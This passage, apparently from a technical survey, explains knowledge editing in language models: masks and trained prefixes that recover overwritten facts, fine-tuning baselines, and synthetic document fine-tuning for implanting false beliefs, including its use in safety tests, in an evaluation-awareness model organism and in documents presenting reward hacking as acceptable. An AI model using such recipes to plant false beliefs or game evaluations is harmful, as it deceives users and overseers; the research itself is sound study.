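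KL compares the masked model's output probabilities with the original model's, and β sets its weight. The second term penalises the mask if s, the share of entries it deletes, exceeds 10 per cent. The third term is zero only when the old object's log probability exceeds the new one's by at least 3, which makes the old object at least about 20 times as likely. During training, the entries of K could take any value between 0 and 1, and a threshold then set each to 0 or 1.

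For MEMIT, they inserted 1,000 facts in one batch and trained a mask for only one of the edited layers. They tested the masks on 1,700 other ROME edits and 1,000 other MEMIT edits. In the table, an edit is reversed if the masked model assigns the old object a higher probability than the new one.

| Method and model | Entries deleted | Unseen edits reversed | Top token same as before the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
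| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 77% |
| ROME, LLaMA-3.2 3B | 10.0% | 79% | 72% |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT, LLaMA-3.2 3B | 8.8% | 78% | 65% |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 7B | 7.9% | 70% | 60% |

Without the mask, the edited models preferred the old object at most 7 per cent of the time, and less than 2 per cent in most settings. The mask also repaired some of the damage ROME did to GPT-2 XL. Editing raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, from 17.8 to 44.5, and the mask lowered it to 25.7. In LLaMA-3.2, the mask raised perplexity slightly.

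### Over-attention

To find out what the mask removes, Holmov and colleagues used the logit lens to measure how much each layer adds to the answer's logit. In GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit raised the edited layer's contribution from a baseline of 0.13 to 4.55. Attention layers soon after it also added far more to the new answer's logit than they normally add to a true answer's. In LLaMA-3.2, the edited layer's contribution changed only modestly, and the large increase came in attention layers 19 to 21. The mask reduced or eliminated these increases in both models.

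Holmov and colleagues call this over-attention and argue that it is how the edits work. In their account, the edited layer writes an exaggerated signal, later attention layers carry it to the answer, and it outweighs the old fact. Later MLP layers followed broadly similar paths for old and new facts, which the researchers interpret as continued processing of the original knowledge. But similar paths don't establish that these layers are retrieving the old fact.

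The LLaMA-3.2 results also need some caution. Editing raised the average probability of the answer only from about 0.002 to 0.02 per cent, compared with a rise from 4.5 to 87 per cent in GPT-2 XL, so "reversal" in LLaMA-3.2 often involves comparing two very unlikely words.

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, use the term differently. They measured the attention weights from the last token to earlier ones. The more an edit shifted these weights, the more likely the model was to give the new object where it shouldn't. The largest shift in any one head mattered more than the total across heads, and the excess attention went mainly to the last token of the subject. In the tower's case, a few heads at the end of the sentence would attend too strongly to "Tower", and the model would wrongly give "Rome" in answers to other questions.

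Both results may have the same cause, since a head that attends more strongly to an exaggerated vector adds more of it to the output. But a head can also add more to "Rome" even if its attention weights don't change, because the vector at "Tower" now contains more of "Rome".

### What the mask proves

The reversals are good evidence that the edits suppress the old fact rather than erase it. The GPT-2 XL mask reversed 77 per cent of ROME edits even for ten relations that were absent from its training, and the LLaMA-3.2 mask reversed 59 per cent. The GPT-2 XL mask has about ten million entries, so it might have learned which answers tend to be true for each kind of question, but a mask that had learned only this would probably have reversed fewer of these edits.

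Recovery doesn't show, however, that the model stores the old fact somewhere else. The edited matrix is the old matrix plus an update, and most of what the old one did for the tower is still in it. With k for the tower's key and W for the original matrix, the new value is

v = Wk + g,

where g is the gap that ROME adds. Deleting from v everything that lies along the direction of g leaves the old value Wk without its own component in that direction. In the two-dimensional example, the old value was (1, 0), the new one (0, 1) and the gap (−1, 1). Removing the direction of the gap turns both values into (0.5, 0.5). There the edit destroys one of two dimensions, but in GPT-2 XL it would destroy one of 1,600. "Paris" could therefore come back from the edited layer itself, with no help from any other layer.

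*Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* describes a method for reversing an edit without access to the original weights. The method uses a singular value decomposition, which writes the edited weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, ordered by size. The edit tends to dominate the largest pieces, so dropping them and keeping the rest removes much of the edit.

Deleting the 30 per cent of entries that ROME had changed most reversed more than 90 per cent of edits in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2. The learned mask needed to delete only a tenth of the entries. Just 18 per cent of those were among the ones ROME had changed most, so the mask removes a good deal of the original matrix along with the edit. It isn't clear why those particular entries matter.

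Holmov and colleagues also ran ROME with the mask already active, and its success rate fell from 98 to 38 per cent. They conclude that edits need this mechanism. It clearly helps, but 38 per cent of the edits succeeded without the masked entries, so it isn't always necessary. Some edits may also have failed just because part of the matrix was missing, whichever part it was. ROME calculates its update so that the whole matrix returns v for the tower's key, and if the mask deletes a tenth of that matrix, the layer returns something else. Repeating the test with a random mask of the same size would show how much of the drop this explains.

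### When a prompt brings the old answer back

A user can sometimes get the old answer without changing the weights. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to a plain question but returns to the old one when certain text is placed before the question. They used three kinds of prefix, which for the Eiffel Tower, where the old answer is Paris, would be a summary of the Wikipedia article on Paris, the word "Paris" repeated several times, and the leading question "Is the Eiffel Tower located in Paris?"

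The table gives the percentage of cases in which an edited LLaMA3-8B-Instruct returned to the old answer.

| Method | Summary | Repetition | Leading question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 49 | 31 | 29 |
| ROME | 55 | 62 | 38 |
| MEMIT | 53 | 40 | 37 |
| AlphaEdit | 73 | 68 | 35 |

Xie and colleagues kept only cases that had already reverted after an edit with ROME, MEMIT or MEND, so these figures don't estimate how often edits fail in general. Every prefix also contains the old answer, and models readily repeat text from the prompt. A fair control would put "Oslo" in the prefix instead. If the edited model then answers "Oslo" as often as it answered "Paris", the prefix is supplying the answer, and the result is weak evidence about what the weights retain.

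The internal evidence has the same weakness. Xie and colleagues copied vectors from a run with the prefix into a run without it. Copying early-layer vectors at the last subject token made the new answer less likely. Copying late-layer vectors at the last token of the prompt made the old answer more likely than the new one. They then used the logit lens to pick out a handful of late attention heads. Zeroing those heads in LLaMA3-8B-Instruct after ROME edits lowered the old answer's probability from 57 to 36 per cent and raised the new answer's from 16 to 21 per cent. Similar ablations in two Qwen2.5 models also helped only partly.

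So these heads contribute to the reversal, but the result would be the same whether they copy "Paris" from the prefix or retrieve it from the weights. The old answer ranked below the new one at the subject token throughout the early layers, which suggests that the prefix didn't revive the old fact there.

Late attention thus seems to help edits succeed in one study and fail in the other. These results are compatible, since heads at the last token carry forward whatever information is present at earlier positions. On a plain prompt, that is the exaggerated signal for "Rome", but a prefix about Paris adds a competing source.

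### Recovery without naming the answer

Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, avoided putting the old answer in the prompt. They left the edited weights unchanged and trained a prefix of 16 vectors, which sit before the question where word embeddings would normally go. The training rewarded the prefix for making old answers likely, ranking them above the new ones and matching the unedited model's output probabilities, and it penalised changes to unrelated text. They trained each prefix on 1,000 edited facts and tested it on 1,000 others, so the prefix couldn't simply store the answers to the test questions.

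With a trained prefix, the edited model's top token matched the unedited model's for 80 per cent of the test facts across GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 3 8B and five editing methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit. Old facts were no harder to recover after AlphaEdit than after MEMIT. Prefixes trained on models edited with one method also worked on models edited with another. A prefix made of 16 ordinary tokens recovered 49 per cent of the facts, but it is more worrying in practice because anyone who knows it can type it into a chat window.

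For the MEMIT edits, Baser and colleagues then measured how strongly the weight update still acted when the prefix was present. At each edited layer, they multiplied the update by the subject's key and took the length of the result. The prefix reduced the total of these lengths by 82 per cent in GPT-2 XL, 87 per cent in GPT-J and 64 per cent in Llama 3. This makes sense because the update acts only to the extent that the current key resembles the one the editor used. A prefix that shifts the key can therefore make the model handle the tower almost as if nobody had edited it.

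The update weakened by a similar amount for the facts that the prefix failed to recover, so while weakening the edit may be necessary, something else determines whether the old answer returns. The logit lens showed the old answer gaining support in the later layers, about where it emerges in an unedited model. Baser and colleagues don't claim to have found the cause.

The prefix also helps unedited models. Averaged over all settings, it raised the share of facts they recalled correctly from 36 to 55 per cent. It must do more than undo edits, perhaps by prompting the model to give a short factual answer. A recovered "Paris" shows that the edited model can still produce the old answer, but the old fact may be less accessible than it was before the edit, since the prefix might make even a weakened memory easier to reach. The fifth of facts that the prefix didn't recover may not have been erased,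 because a better prefix might recover them.

### Do other circuits undo an edit?

Researchers have measured which answer different layers support in edited models. Later attention layers reinforce the new answer on the edited prompt in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2. After MEMIT edits, the old answer loses support in the late layers of GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 3. The later layers therefore mostly support the edit when the prompt has no added prefix, but the old answer returns when someone adds a prefix or deletes weights.

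The idea that other components counteract an edit comes from ablations. Ahmad and colleagues varied the strength of the core neurons in steps and recorded how each later component responded, but none of the experiments on edited models did this for an edit. The reversals seen so far have simpler explanations, such as a prefix that names the old answer or one that changes the subject's key.

### A checking procedure

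Someone who has edited the tower's location can check most of this in the following order. Several of the steps require a copy of the original model.

1. Before editing, find out whether the rest of the network can produce "Paris" without the layer to be edited. Replace that layer's MLP output at "Tower" with its average over other subjects. If the model still says "Paris", an edit to that layer alone can't erase the fact. Self-repair doesn't spoil this test, because the aim is to learn what the remaining layers can do.

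2. After editing, record the logits of both cities on the edited prompt and on paraphrases, and compare them with the original model's. If "Rome" has risen and "Paris" has barely moved, the edit has outvoted the old answer. A fall in "Paris" is compatible with either suppression or erasure.

3. Try to bring the old answer back. Start with descriptions and long passages that don't mention Paris, then use prefixes that do. Repeat the second kind with "Oslo" in place of "Paris", and count only the reversals that the control doesn't explain.

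4. To look for compensation, apply the weight update at several strengths, for example a quarter, a half, three quarters and all of it. At each strength, use direct logit attribution to measure how much every later head and MLP layer favours "Rome" over "Paris". A component that favours "Rome" less as the edit gets stronger is a candidate counterweight. Holding its output at the value from the unedited model tests whether its response really weakens the edit.

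5. If leaking the old fact would do harm, attack the edit properly. Make a few hundred or more edits with the same method, train a prefix or mask on some of them, and test it on the rest. Include subjects whose original answer the model never knew, to see how often the attack produces a right answer by guessing. If it recovers the old fact, the edit was suppression. If it fails, the fact may be gone, or the attack may have been too weak to find it.

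## Fine-tuning a model on the new fact

Fine-tuning needs no formula for the weight change. The editor supplies text, and gradient descent determines how far each weight moves. The smallest training set is one sentence, such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in Rome." The usual loss is

loss = −Σ log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}),

where x_t is the token at position t and the sum runs over the whole sentence.

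Full fine-tuning can adjust every weight in the model. In LoRA, the small trained addition to a weight matrix W is the product of two thin matrices, B and A:

W′ = W + BA.

In an MLP layer of GPT-2 XL, W_out has 1,600 rows and 6,400 columns, or about 10.2 million entries. At rank 64, B has 64 columns and A has 64 rows, so together they hold 512,000 numbers. This saves memory but can reduce accuracy somewhat. In *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning*, Gangadhar and Stratos (2024) inserted 10,000 CounterFact facts into GPT-2 XL with full fine-tuning and with LoRA. The model favoured the new object on 91.2 per cent of paraphrases after full fine-tuning and 86.5 per cent after LoRA.

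When fine-tuning goes wrong, it usually either changes facts about neighbouring subjects or fails to carry over to paraphrases, as their comparison of single edits in the same model shows. Plain fine-tuning made the new object more probable than the old one on every edited prompt and 88 per cent of paraphrases, but accuracy on neighbouring subjects fell from 78 to 40 per cent. With a tight limit on how far the weights could move, accuracy on neighbouring subjects was 70 per cent and success on edited prompts was 99 per cent, but success on paraphrases was only 49 per cent. Plain fine-tuning might therefore make the model place the Louvre in Rome along with the Eiffel Tower, while the limited version might teach it little more than the sentence it trained on.

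### Why fine-tuning looked like a weak baseline

Editing papers long treated these results as a fault of fine-tuning itself, which they said overfits the new fact and forgets others. Gangadhar and Stratos kept the standard algorithm and changed only the loss and the data. The usual loss also trains the model to predict "Eiffel" after "The", which has nothing to do with the edit. They masked the prompt, which leaves

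loss = −log p("Rome" | "The Eiffel Tower is located in").

For each edit, they then added 15 variants of the prompt with random words in front, which they call pseudo-paraphrases, and 20 true facts about other subjects from the dataset's training portion. Including the original sentences, 10,000 edits make 360,000 training sentences. The table shows the percentage of CounterFact prompts on which GPT-J favoured the correct object.

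| Training | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Neighbouring subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 |
| Whole sentence | 79.6 | 58.5 | 36.8 |
| Answer only | 97.1 | 62.1 | 34.7 |
| Answer only, with variants | 100 | 92.5 | 38.0 |
| Answer only, with variants and other facts | 98.8 | 93.6 | 72.0 |
| MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |

Training on the variants made the model answer paraphrases correctly, and training on the unrelated facts provided most of the protection for neighbouring subjects. The retain examples in an IKE prompt serve the same purpose. Training only layers 3 to 5, without LoRA, raised the last two scores to 96.8 and 80.2, well above MEMIT's.

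The protective facts may work less well for other kinds of question, because they came from the same dataset as the test questions and had the same form. The trained model also wrote badly. A fluency score based on the variety of its word sequences fell from 622 to 352. Adding a small loss on Wikipedia text brought the score back to 609 and did little harm to the edits. For single edits on CounterFact, fine-tuning reached 87.3 per cent on paraphrases, compared with 96.4 per cent for ROME.

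Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, found another cause in the code that editing papers had used. The code trained the model on one fact until the model had memorised it, then moved to the next without returning to earlier ones. Ordinary fine-tuning goes through the whole dataset several times. Yang and colleagues compared the two orders on 1,000 zsRE facts, updating the weights after every example in both cases. The table gives success rates for a common fine-tuning baseline called FT-M.

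| Model | Edited prompt, one fact at a time | Edited prompt, repeated passes | Paraphrases, one fact at a time | Paraphrases, repeated passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 75.3 | 99.7 | 67.2 | 91.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 41.1 | 100 | 24.6 | 83.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.7 | 99.8 | 34.6 | 77.6 |

To see which facts the model lost, the researchers split the 1,000 facts into five groups. After LLaMA-3-8B had been trained on the groups in order, one fact at a time, it answered 96 per cent of the last group correctly but only 51 per cent of the first, because later facts had overwritten earlier ones. When training made repeated passes over the facts instead, the model answered at least 97 per cent of every group correctly.

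The order doesn't explain every failure. Another baseline, FT-L, scored close to zero with either order because this implementation trained only on the last token of the answer. Repeated passes alone still left FT-M models worse at general tasks. Averaging the gradient over a larger batch of facts before each update reduced this damage but slightly lowered performance on paraphrases.

In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the choice of which weights to train had less effect on whether the model learned the fact than on how well it handled paraphrases and kept its general ability. They fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B separately at 160 places, trying the whole layer, the attention weights, the whole MLP, and each of two MLP matrices in each of 32 layers. Training almost anywhere produced near-perfect answers to the edited questions, which agrees with Hase and colleagues' finding that edits succeed at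 layers where causal tracing doesn't find the fact. The model handled paraphrases best after training in early layers, around 3 to 8, and after training larger parts of a layer. It kept the most general ability after training small parts of later layers. Yang and colleagues gave priority to general ability and chose W_out in layer 22 for LLaMA-3-8B, all of layer 23 for Mistral-7B, and W_out in layer 6 for Qwen2.5-7B.

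Yang and colleagues used the resulting method, LocFT-BF, for 100,000 edits and on models of up to 72 billion parameters. It beat the best competing editors' success rate by 33.7 per cent on average. Some of that advantage may come from a looser task, since LocFT-BF can train on earlier facts again, while MEMIT and AlphaEdit don't. When a new fact arrives, LocFT-BF either retrains on the whole collection or waits until there are enough facts for a batch, so the earlier edits must be stored.

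### Synthetic documents, step by step

All of this training uses short statements of the fact. To plan a holiday or estimate a city's tourist income as if the tower were in Rome, the model probably needs to train on text that uses the fact in similar ways. SDF provides such text. Slocum and colleagues ran it as follows.

They begin with the universe context, which keeps the documents consistent with one another. Without it, one document might describe engineers moving the tower to Rome last year, while another describes Gustave Eiffel building it there.

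A language model then generates a list of document types, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. It generates specific ideas for each type and writes a full document for each idea. For the tower, one type might be a structural survey, and one idea might be a report on how Roman summers affect the ironwork. Without these steps, a request for 40,000 documents about the tower would probably produce thousands of near-copies.

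Next, the model criticises and revises its drafts. To find out what the revision should fix, Slocum and colleagues started from poor documents, which were vague, contradicted the universe context in places and contained leftovers such as a blank where a name should be. Belief improved substantially when the documents were made consistent and stated the fact more directly, but making them look realistic mattered much less. One round of revision helped, but a second made no difference or made the results slightly worse.

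Before each finished document they put a short fixed tag, and they left the tag out of the loss:

loss = −Σ log p(x_t | tag, x_1, …, x_{t−1}),

where the sum runs over the document's tokens only. The model therefore learns to write about the tower's move when it sees the tag, but it doesn't learn to produce the tag. The tag and the 40,000 ordinary web documents in the training mixture both keep the model from bringing up the new fact in answers to unrelated questions. Including the tag in the loss weakened the implanted belief on some tests.

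Finally, they used rank-64 LoRA to train Llama 3.3 70B Instruct for one pass over the mixture. Beliefs implanted this way generally did better on tests of belief depth than those implanted by prompting or AlphaEdit, though beliefs in egregiously false claims remained fragile.

### What makes the documents work

Document diversity matters most when the model has to apply the fact. Slocum and colleagues kept the total at 40,000 documents and varied the number of distinct instructions used to generate them. At the low end, every document was a paraphrase of the universe context. Models trained on these paraphrases answered direct questions about the fact about as well as models trained on diverse documents, but they did much worse on questions about its indirect consequences. For example, a model trained on paraphrases could tell a tourist where the tower is and still plan the rest of the trip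 around Paris. Training on documents also worked better than training on plain explanatory text with the same number of tokens.

The apparent authority of the sources had little effect when Slocum and colleagues rewrote the documents to cite real institutions, invented ones or none. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so it's hard to know which change was responsible.

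Repetition can replace some of the documents. With the number of training steps fixed, a smaller set seen many times worked well for plausible facts. But for one egregious fact, belief on open-ended questions fell from 80 to 50 per cent when the set shrank from 40,000 documents to 2,000. Repetition can also make up for a smaller adapter. A rank-1 adapter did much worse than a rank-64 adapter after one pass over the data but implanted strong beliefs after ten.

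Invented conversations can replace documents, provided the model trains on the user's messages as well as the assistant's replies. Training only on the replies, which is the standard practice, gave weaker results. Adding a persuasive system prompt to a model already trained with synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) slightly strengthened belief in some plausible facts but weakened belief in egregious ones.

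Later projects have used different amounts of text. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) took 11 key facts from its universe context and used 75 document types per fact and 40 ideas per type, for a total of 33,000 ideas. Each idea yielded one to ten documents. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained on about 56,000 documents, or 200 million tokens, ten times as many tokens as Slocum and colleagues used for one fact. Its documents described reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in a training task's scoring, as compatible with good behaviour.

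### Adapting the recipe

In May 2026 Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published notes titled *practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* on the forum LessWrong. Its researchers wanted false information to influence what models did in safety tests, but their models often ignored the new facts during a task, even though they could state them when asked. This is a different problem from the one that the tag and web text address. To make the models more likely to raise the facts unprompted, the researchers left out the tag and, in some experiments, the web text as well.

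Making the documents resemble the task also helped. If the test asks a model to rewrite software in TypeScript, a document about what European regulators require when someone rewrites a TypeScript service may have an effect, while one about their general preferences may not. Putting the test's own prompt in front of the training documents had the strongest effect when it worked, but it badly damaged some models' ability to hold a conversation, and Apollo's researchers largely stopped doing it. It also weakens the test as evidence, because a model trained on the test prompt may not use the fact anywhere else.

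They advise generating about five documents, reading them, correcting the universe context and the instructions, and repeating. Reading the documents matters because the generating model overuses certain names and phrases. At one point, "Sarah Chen" occurred 439,000 times in their data. They fixed this by listing names and phrases to avoid and by adding randomly generated names to the instructions.

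For a single pass they used about 9,600 documents averaging 2,100 tokens, roughly as many tokens in total as Slocum and colleagues' 40,000 shorter documents. With total training tokens fixed, three passes over a smaller set gave the best recall in several experiments. Most of this work used the open models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. In 2 to 10 per cent of cases, the larger model ran on into random text instead of ending its answer properly, and adding stop tokens to the documents wasn't enough to fix this. Kimi K2.5 almost never had this problem.

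The problem may come from running SDF on a model that has already learned to be a chat assistant. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, propose a way round it that they call grafting. They train the adapter on the base model, as it was before chat training, and then add the learned change Δ to the chat model's weights:

θ_grafted = θ_chat + Δ.

The result approximates a model trained on the documents before its chat training, without the need to repeat the chat training. On five false claims in Qwen3-14B, grafting implanted the beliefs less strongly than ordinary SDF, scoring 82 compared with 93, but did much less damage to the model's other beliefs and abilities. On Llama 3.3 70B, with documents that described a hidden habit of the model, grafting produced slightly stronger belief in the documents' invented organisations and products than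 ordinary SDF did. But the grafted model showed the habit much less, scoring 42.5 compared with 74.6 for ordinary SDF and 27.2 for the unmodified model.

Nutter and colleagues also found that the tag lowered Qwen3-14B's behaviour score by 12.8 points after ordinary SDF and by 9.6 after grafting, which supports Apollo's decision to drop it. Slocum and colleagues found that the tag did little harm to belief, but they were measuring belief rather than behaviour. An editor who wants correct answers about the tower can therefore keep the tag, while one who wants the model to act on the fact unprompted may have to test training without it.

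### Copying a prompt's effect into the weights

A model can often reason well about a fact in its prompt. Context distillation trains the model to behave without the prompt as it does with it. *Propagating Knowledge Updates to LMs Through Distillation* (Padmanabhan, Onoe and colleagues, 2023) used this method to teach models about new people, products and events from a one-sentence definition of each.

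They first had a language model write five continuations of the definition, each of which mentioned the subject by name. For the tower, the definition d might be "The Eiffel Tower is an iron tower in Rome", and one continuation c might be "Visitors to the Eiffel Tower can walk to the Colosseum." A fixed copy of the original model, the teacher, reads the definition and then the continuation. The model in training, the student, reads only the continuation. If the subject's name ends at token ℓ and the continuation has n tokens, the loss is

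loss = 1/(n − ℓ) · Σ KL( p_teacher(· | d, c_1 … c_{j−1}) ‖ p_student(· | c_1 … c_{j−1}) ),

summed over tokens j from ℓ + 1 to n. At "Colosseum", the teacher has read that the tower is in Rome and the student hasn't, so their predictions differ and the student's weights change. At "to", both probably predict much the same thing, and the loss there is close to zero. Tokens before the name don't count, because the student can't yet know that the sentence is about the tower, and training on them could make it expect Rome everywhere.

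This target is softer than the one in ordinary fine-tuning. If the teacher gives "Rome" a probability of 80 per cent at some point in the text, the loss at that point is lowest when the student also gives it 80 per cent. Ordinary fine-tuning on "Rome" keeps pushing the probability towards 100 per cent.

Padmanabhan and colleagues tested whether models make inferences that a definition supports but doesn't state. For example, given that *Dracula* is a horror series, a model should choose "scared" from a list of options to complete "Dracula makes me". The table gives accuracy on such questions about the new subject, then on similar questions about other subjects.

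| Method | GPT-Neo-1.3B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 34.1 / 34.1 | 32.9 / 32.9 |
| Fine-tuning on the definition | 57.7 / 18.3 | 62.9 / 24.1 |
| Fine-tuning on definition and continuations | 66.5 / 28.8 | 59.4 / 33.8 |
| Distillation, model's own continuations | 61.8 / 32.6 | 58.2 / 31.4 |
| Distillation, GPT-3.5's continuations | 65.9 / 32.5 | 65.3 / 28.7 |
| Definition in the prompt | 60.0 / 34.1 | 64.1 / 32.9 |

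Distillation roughly matched the prompt it was copying, and in GPT-Neo it did far less harm to knowledge of other subjects than fine-tuning on the definition. With GPT-3.5's continuations it did slightly better than the prompt, perhaps because GPT-3.5 added information about the subject. Fine-tuning on the same continuations came close to distillation, or did better on one of the two measures, so much of the gain may come from the varied text. The subjects were also new to the models, so this experiment doesn't test whether distillation can replace an answer the student already has, as it would need to for the tower.

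Distillation also copies the teacher's failures. If the teacher ignores the definition in its prompt and outputs "Paris", the student learns to do the same. A better teacher might help. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes training on synthetic documents that makes a model believe facts in its prompt more firmly, though less firmly than SDF does.

Consistent In-Context Editing (ICE) deals with the problem by adding the right answer to the objective. Qi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Editing*, start from a question q, a new answer x* and a context c that states the fact. They want the model to respond in the same way with and without the context:

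p_θ(x | c, q) = p_θ(x | q).

A model that answers "Paris" in both cases satisfies this condition too, so the full loss has a second term:

loss = −log p_θ(x* | q) + λ · KL( p_θ(x | c, q) ‖ p_θ(x | q) ).

The first term pushes the model towards "Rome", and the second keeps its wording close to what it would write with the fact in its context. λ sets the balance between them. The same weights θ appear on both sides of the KL term, so the optimiser could also reduce this term by training the model to ignore the context. To prevent this, Qi and colleagues hold the left-hand side, the teacher, fixed during each step and recompute it before the next. The teacher therefore improves as the student learns, whereas in Padmanabhan and colleagues' method it never changes.

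In practice, the model reads the context, the question and the correct answer, and continues the text. The program then removes the context and trains the model on the answer plus that continuation. Removing the context is essential to the method. If the model wrote the continuation without it, the loss would be

−log p_θ(x* | q) + KL( p_θ(· | q, x*) ‖ p_θ(· | q, x*) ),

and the second term is zero because it compares a distribution with itself. Training a model on its own continuations therefore adds nothing to ordinary fine-tuning unless the model had extra information when it wrote them.

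Qi and colleagues tested ICE on four datasets, with contexts that GPT-4 wrote, and also gave models new facts one after another. They report that with ICE, models learned the new facts while preserving unrelated answers and fluency better than with the baseline methods. ICE's advantage over fine-tuning depends on the context being relevant to the question and the model using it.

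## What fine-tuning changes inside, compared with edits and prompts

ROME's weight edit is easy to describe because it changes one matrix by a known amount. Fine-tuning on the same fact can change every matrix in the network a little, and many of those changes may have nothing to do with the answer "Rome". One way to find the changes that produce the new answer is to apply them to the original model a few at a time and see when it appears.

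### Swapping weights one token at a time

Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, developed a precise version of this test. It needs two copies of a model, one original and one fine-tuned. A transformer can process text one token at a time, storing at each position the vectors that later attention will need. The experimenter can therefore run "The Eiffel" through the original weights, load the fine-tuned weights for "Tower", and go back to the original ones for the rest of the sentence. The weights of component c at position t are

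W_c(t) = fine-tuned if γ_c(t) = 1, original if γ_c(t) = 0,

where γ is a table of zeros and ones that the experimenter fills in. A component can be as small as a single matrix in a single layer.

Activation patching separates these possibilities less well than grafting does. Suppose someone copies the vector at "in" from layer 20 of the fine-tuned model into the original, and the answer becomes "Rome". The fine-tuned layers at "in" may have produced that answer, or attention may have moved it there from "Tower" several layers earlier. The copied vector contains both contributions, and it overwrites what the original model had computed there. A graft leaves the existing vectors in place and changes only the computation that acts on them.

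Nief and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, Pythia-2.8B, Gemma 1.1 2B and Llama 3.2 1B on the casts of 1,000 invented films. They described each film in about ten ways, some like short articles and some as questions with answers. They tested the models with prompts of the form "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with" and counted an answer as correct if the co-star's name was among the model's five most likely next tokens.

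Nearly all of the new knowledge depended on the weights used at two positions, the first actor's name and the last token. With fine-tuned weights at these positions and original weights everywhere else, the models did almost as well as after full fine-tuning, so the changes at these two positions are sufficient. With the opposite arrangement, the models did about as badly as before training, so they need the changes at one or both of these positions.

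Nief and colleagues call the process at the name "enrichment", which is also the term for how the vector at "Tower" picks up associations in an ordinary model. They call the process at the last token "recall". In recall, the vector at "Tower" needn't contain anything about Rome, because the later layers at "in" supply the city once they receive the monument's identity. The last token was still important when the prompt was a question ending in "An actor named", so the effect doesn't depend on that token being part of the relation.

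A single position was sometimes enough, but the models differed. Recall was much stronger in Gemma and Llama than in GPT-2 XL and Pythia. GPT-2 XL had the strongest enrichment, and it still found many of the names when only the last token had its original weights, which the other three models almost never did. Other positions in GPT-2 XL may extract the name from the enriched vector and pass it on, but Nief and colleagues did not test this.

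GPT-2 XL is also the model on which Meng and colleagues developed ROME, which works entirely by changing what the model adds at the subject. Fine-tuned facts in Gemma and Llama depend more on a step that ROME doesn't change. ROME could still work in newer models, because a fact can be easy to insert where training would not have put it.

Lenient scoring somewhat inflated the single-position results. One Gemma run with fine-tuned weights only at the actor's name counted as a success even though the model gave the correct "Robert" a probability of 1.6 per cent and "a" 36.5 per cent. Stricter scoring left the overall pattern unchanged but made each pathway alone look weaker. Gentler fine-tuning on a mixture that included ordinary web text and film reviews had the same effect.

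In a more natural test, the researchers fine-tuned Gemma on 20 Wikipedia articles about films released after the model was, along with five rewritten versions of each article. The name and the last token together again recovered nearly all of the effect of fine-tuning, but each alone recovered less than it had with the invented films.

Results were also similar when the training data assigned real actors to the wrong real films, which Nief and colleagues describe as overwriting existing information. This overwriting is milder than changing the Eiffel Tower's single location, because an actor has many co-stars and a model can add a new one without losing the others.

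### What changes at the last token

An attention layer ends by multiplying the information it has gathered by an output matrix, O. To find out whether the new facts are stored in this matrix, the rest of the attention layer or the MLP layers, Nief and colleagues had to separate learning the facts from learning the kind of sentence they appear in.

To do this, the experiment used the reversal curse. A "task" model was trained on each pair of actors in only one order, such as Tom Cruise and then Josh Hartnett. A "relation" model was trained on both orders. When a prompt begins with Hartnett, the task model has been trained on similar sentences but hasn't learned that the answer is Cruise.

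The researchers then moved parts of the relation model into the task model at the last token. In Gemma and Llama, moving only the O matrices and MLP layers worked almost as well as moving all of the attention and MLP layers. Most of the effect came from those in the last quarter of the network, and leaving out the O matrices lowered accuracy considerably. The rest of the attention mechanism, which determines which tokens the model attends to, could come from the task model.

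However, it could not come from the original model. When Nief and colleagues assembled a hybrid from all three models, recall needed the task model's attention at the first actor's name as well as at the last token. Fine-tuning therefore seems to teach the attention weights to handle a type of sentence, and to teach the O matrices and late MLP layers at the last token the particular answer. Someone editing weights would normally think of these as one thing.

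Geva and colleagues found that disabling attention harmed recall more than disabling MLP layers, and Chughtai and colleagues found that MLP layers at the last token promote countries in general. Here, the late MLP layers help supply one specific name. Nief and colleagues attribute the difference from Geva's result to their gentler intervention. The results may also differ because the earlier studies examined facts from pretraining, which appear in far more varied text than ten templates.

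### Facts that a model has memorised but doesn't use

A fine-tuned model can recite a new fact perfectly and still be unable to reason with it. Dai, Rao and colleagues measured this in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (2026), using facts from a biomedical and an academic database. Before training, the models could answer at most 6 per cent of the questions.

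Each training question covered one fact, such as which gene or protein is expressed in an embryo (IGFBP3) or which drug targets IGFBP3 (mecasermin). The test question combined the two by asking which drug targets the genes expressed in an embryo. A similar question about the tower would be "Which river flows through the city where the Eiffel Tower stands?", but a model would already know that the Tiber flows through Rome, whereas both the gene and drug facts were new.

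The table gives percentages for the biomedical facts after LoRA fine-tuning for 50 passes over 1,000 facts. The last column gives the results after the researchers moved vectors between layers.

| Model | Single facts | Two-step questions | Two-step questions, best move for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 99.8 | 7.8 | 44.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 99.7 | 11.4 | 54.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.6 | 12.4 | 50.4 |
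| Llama 3.2 1B | 99.4 | 10.2 | 31.6 |
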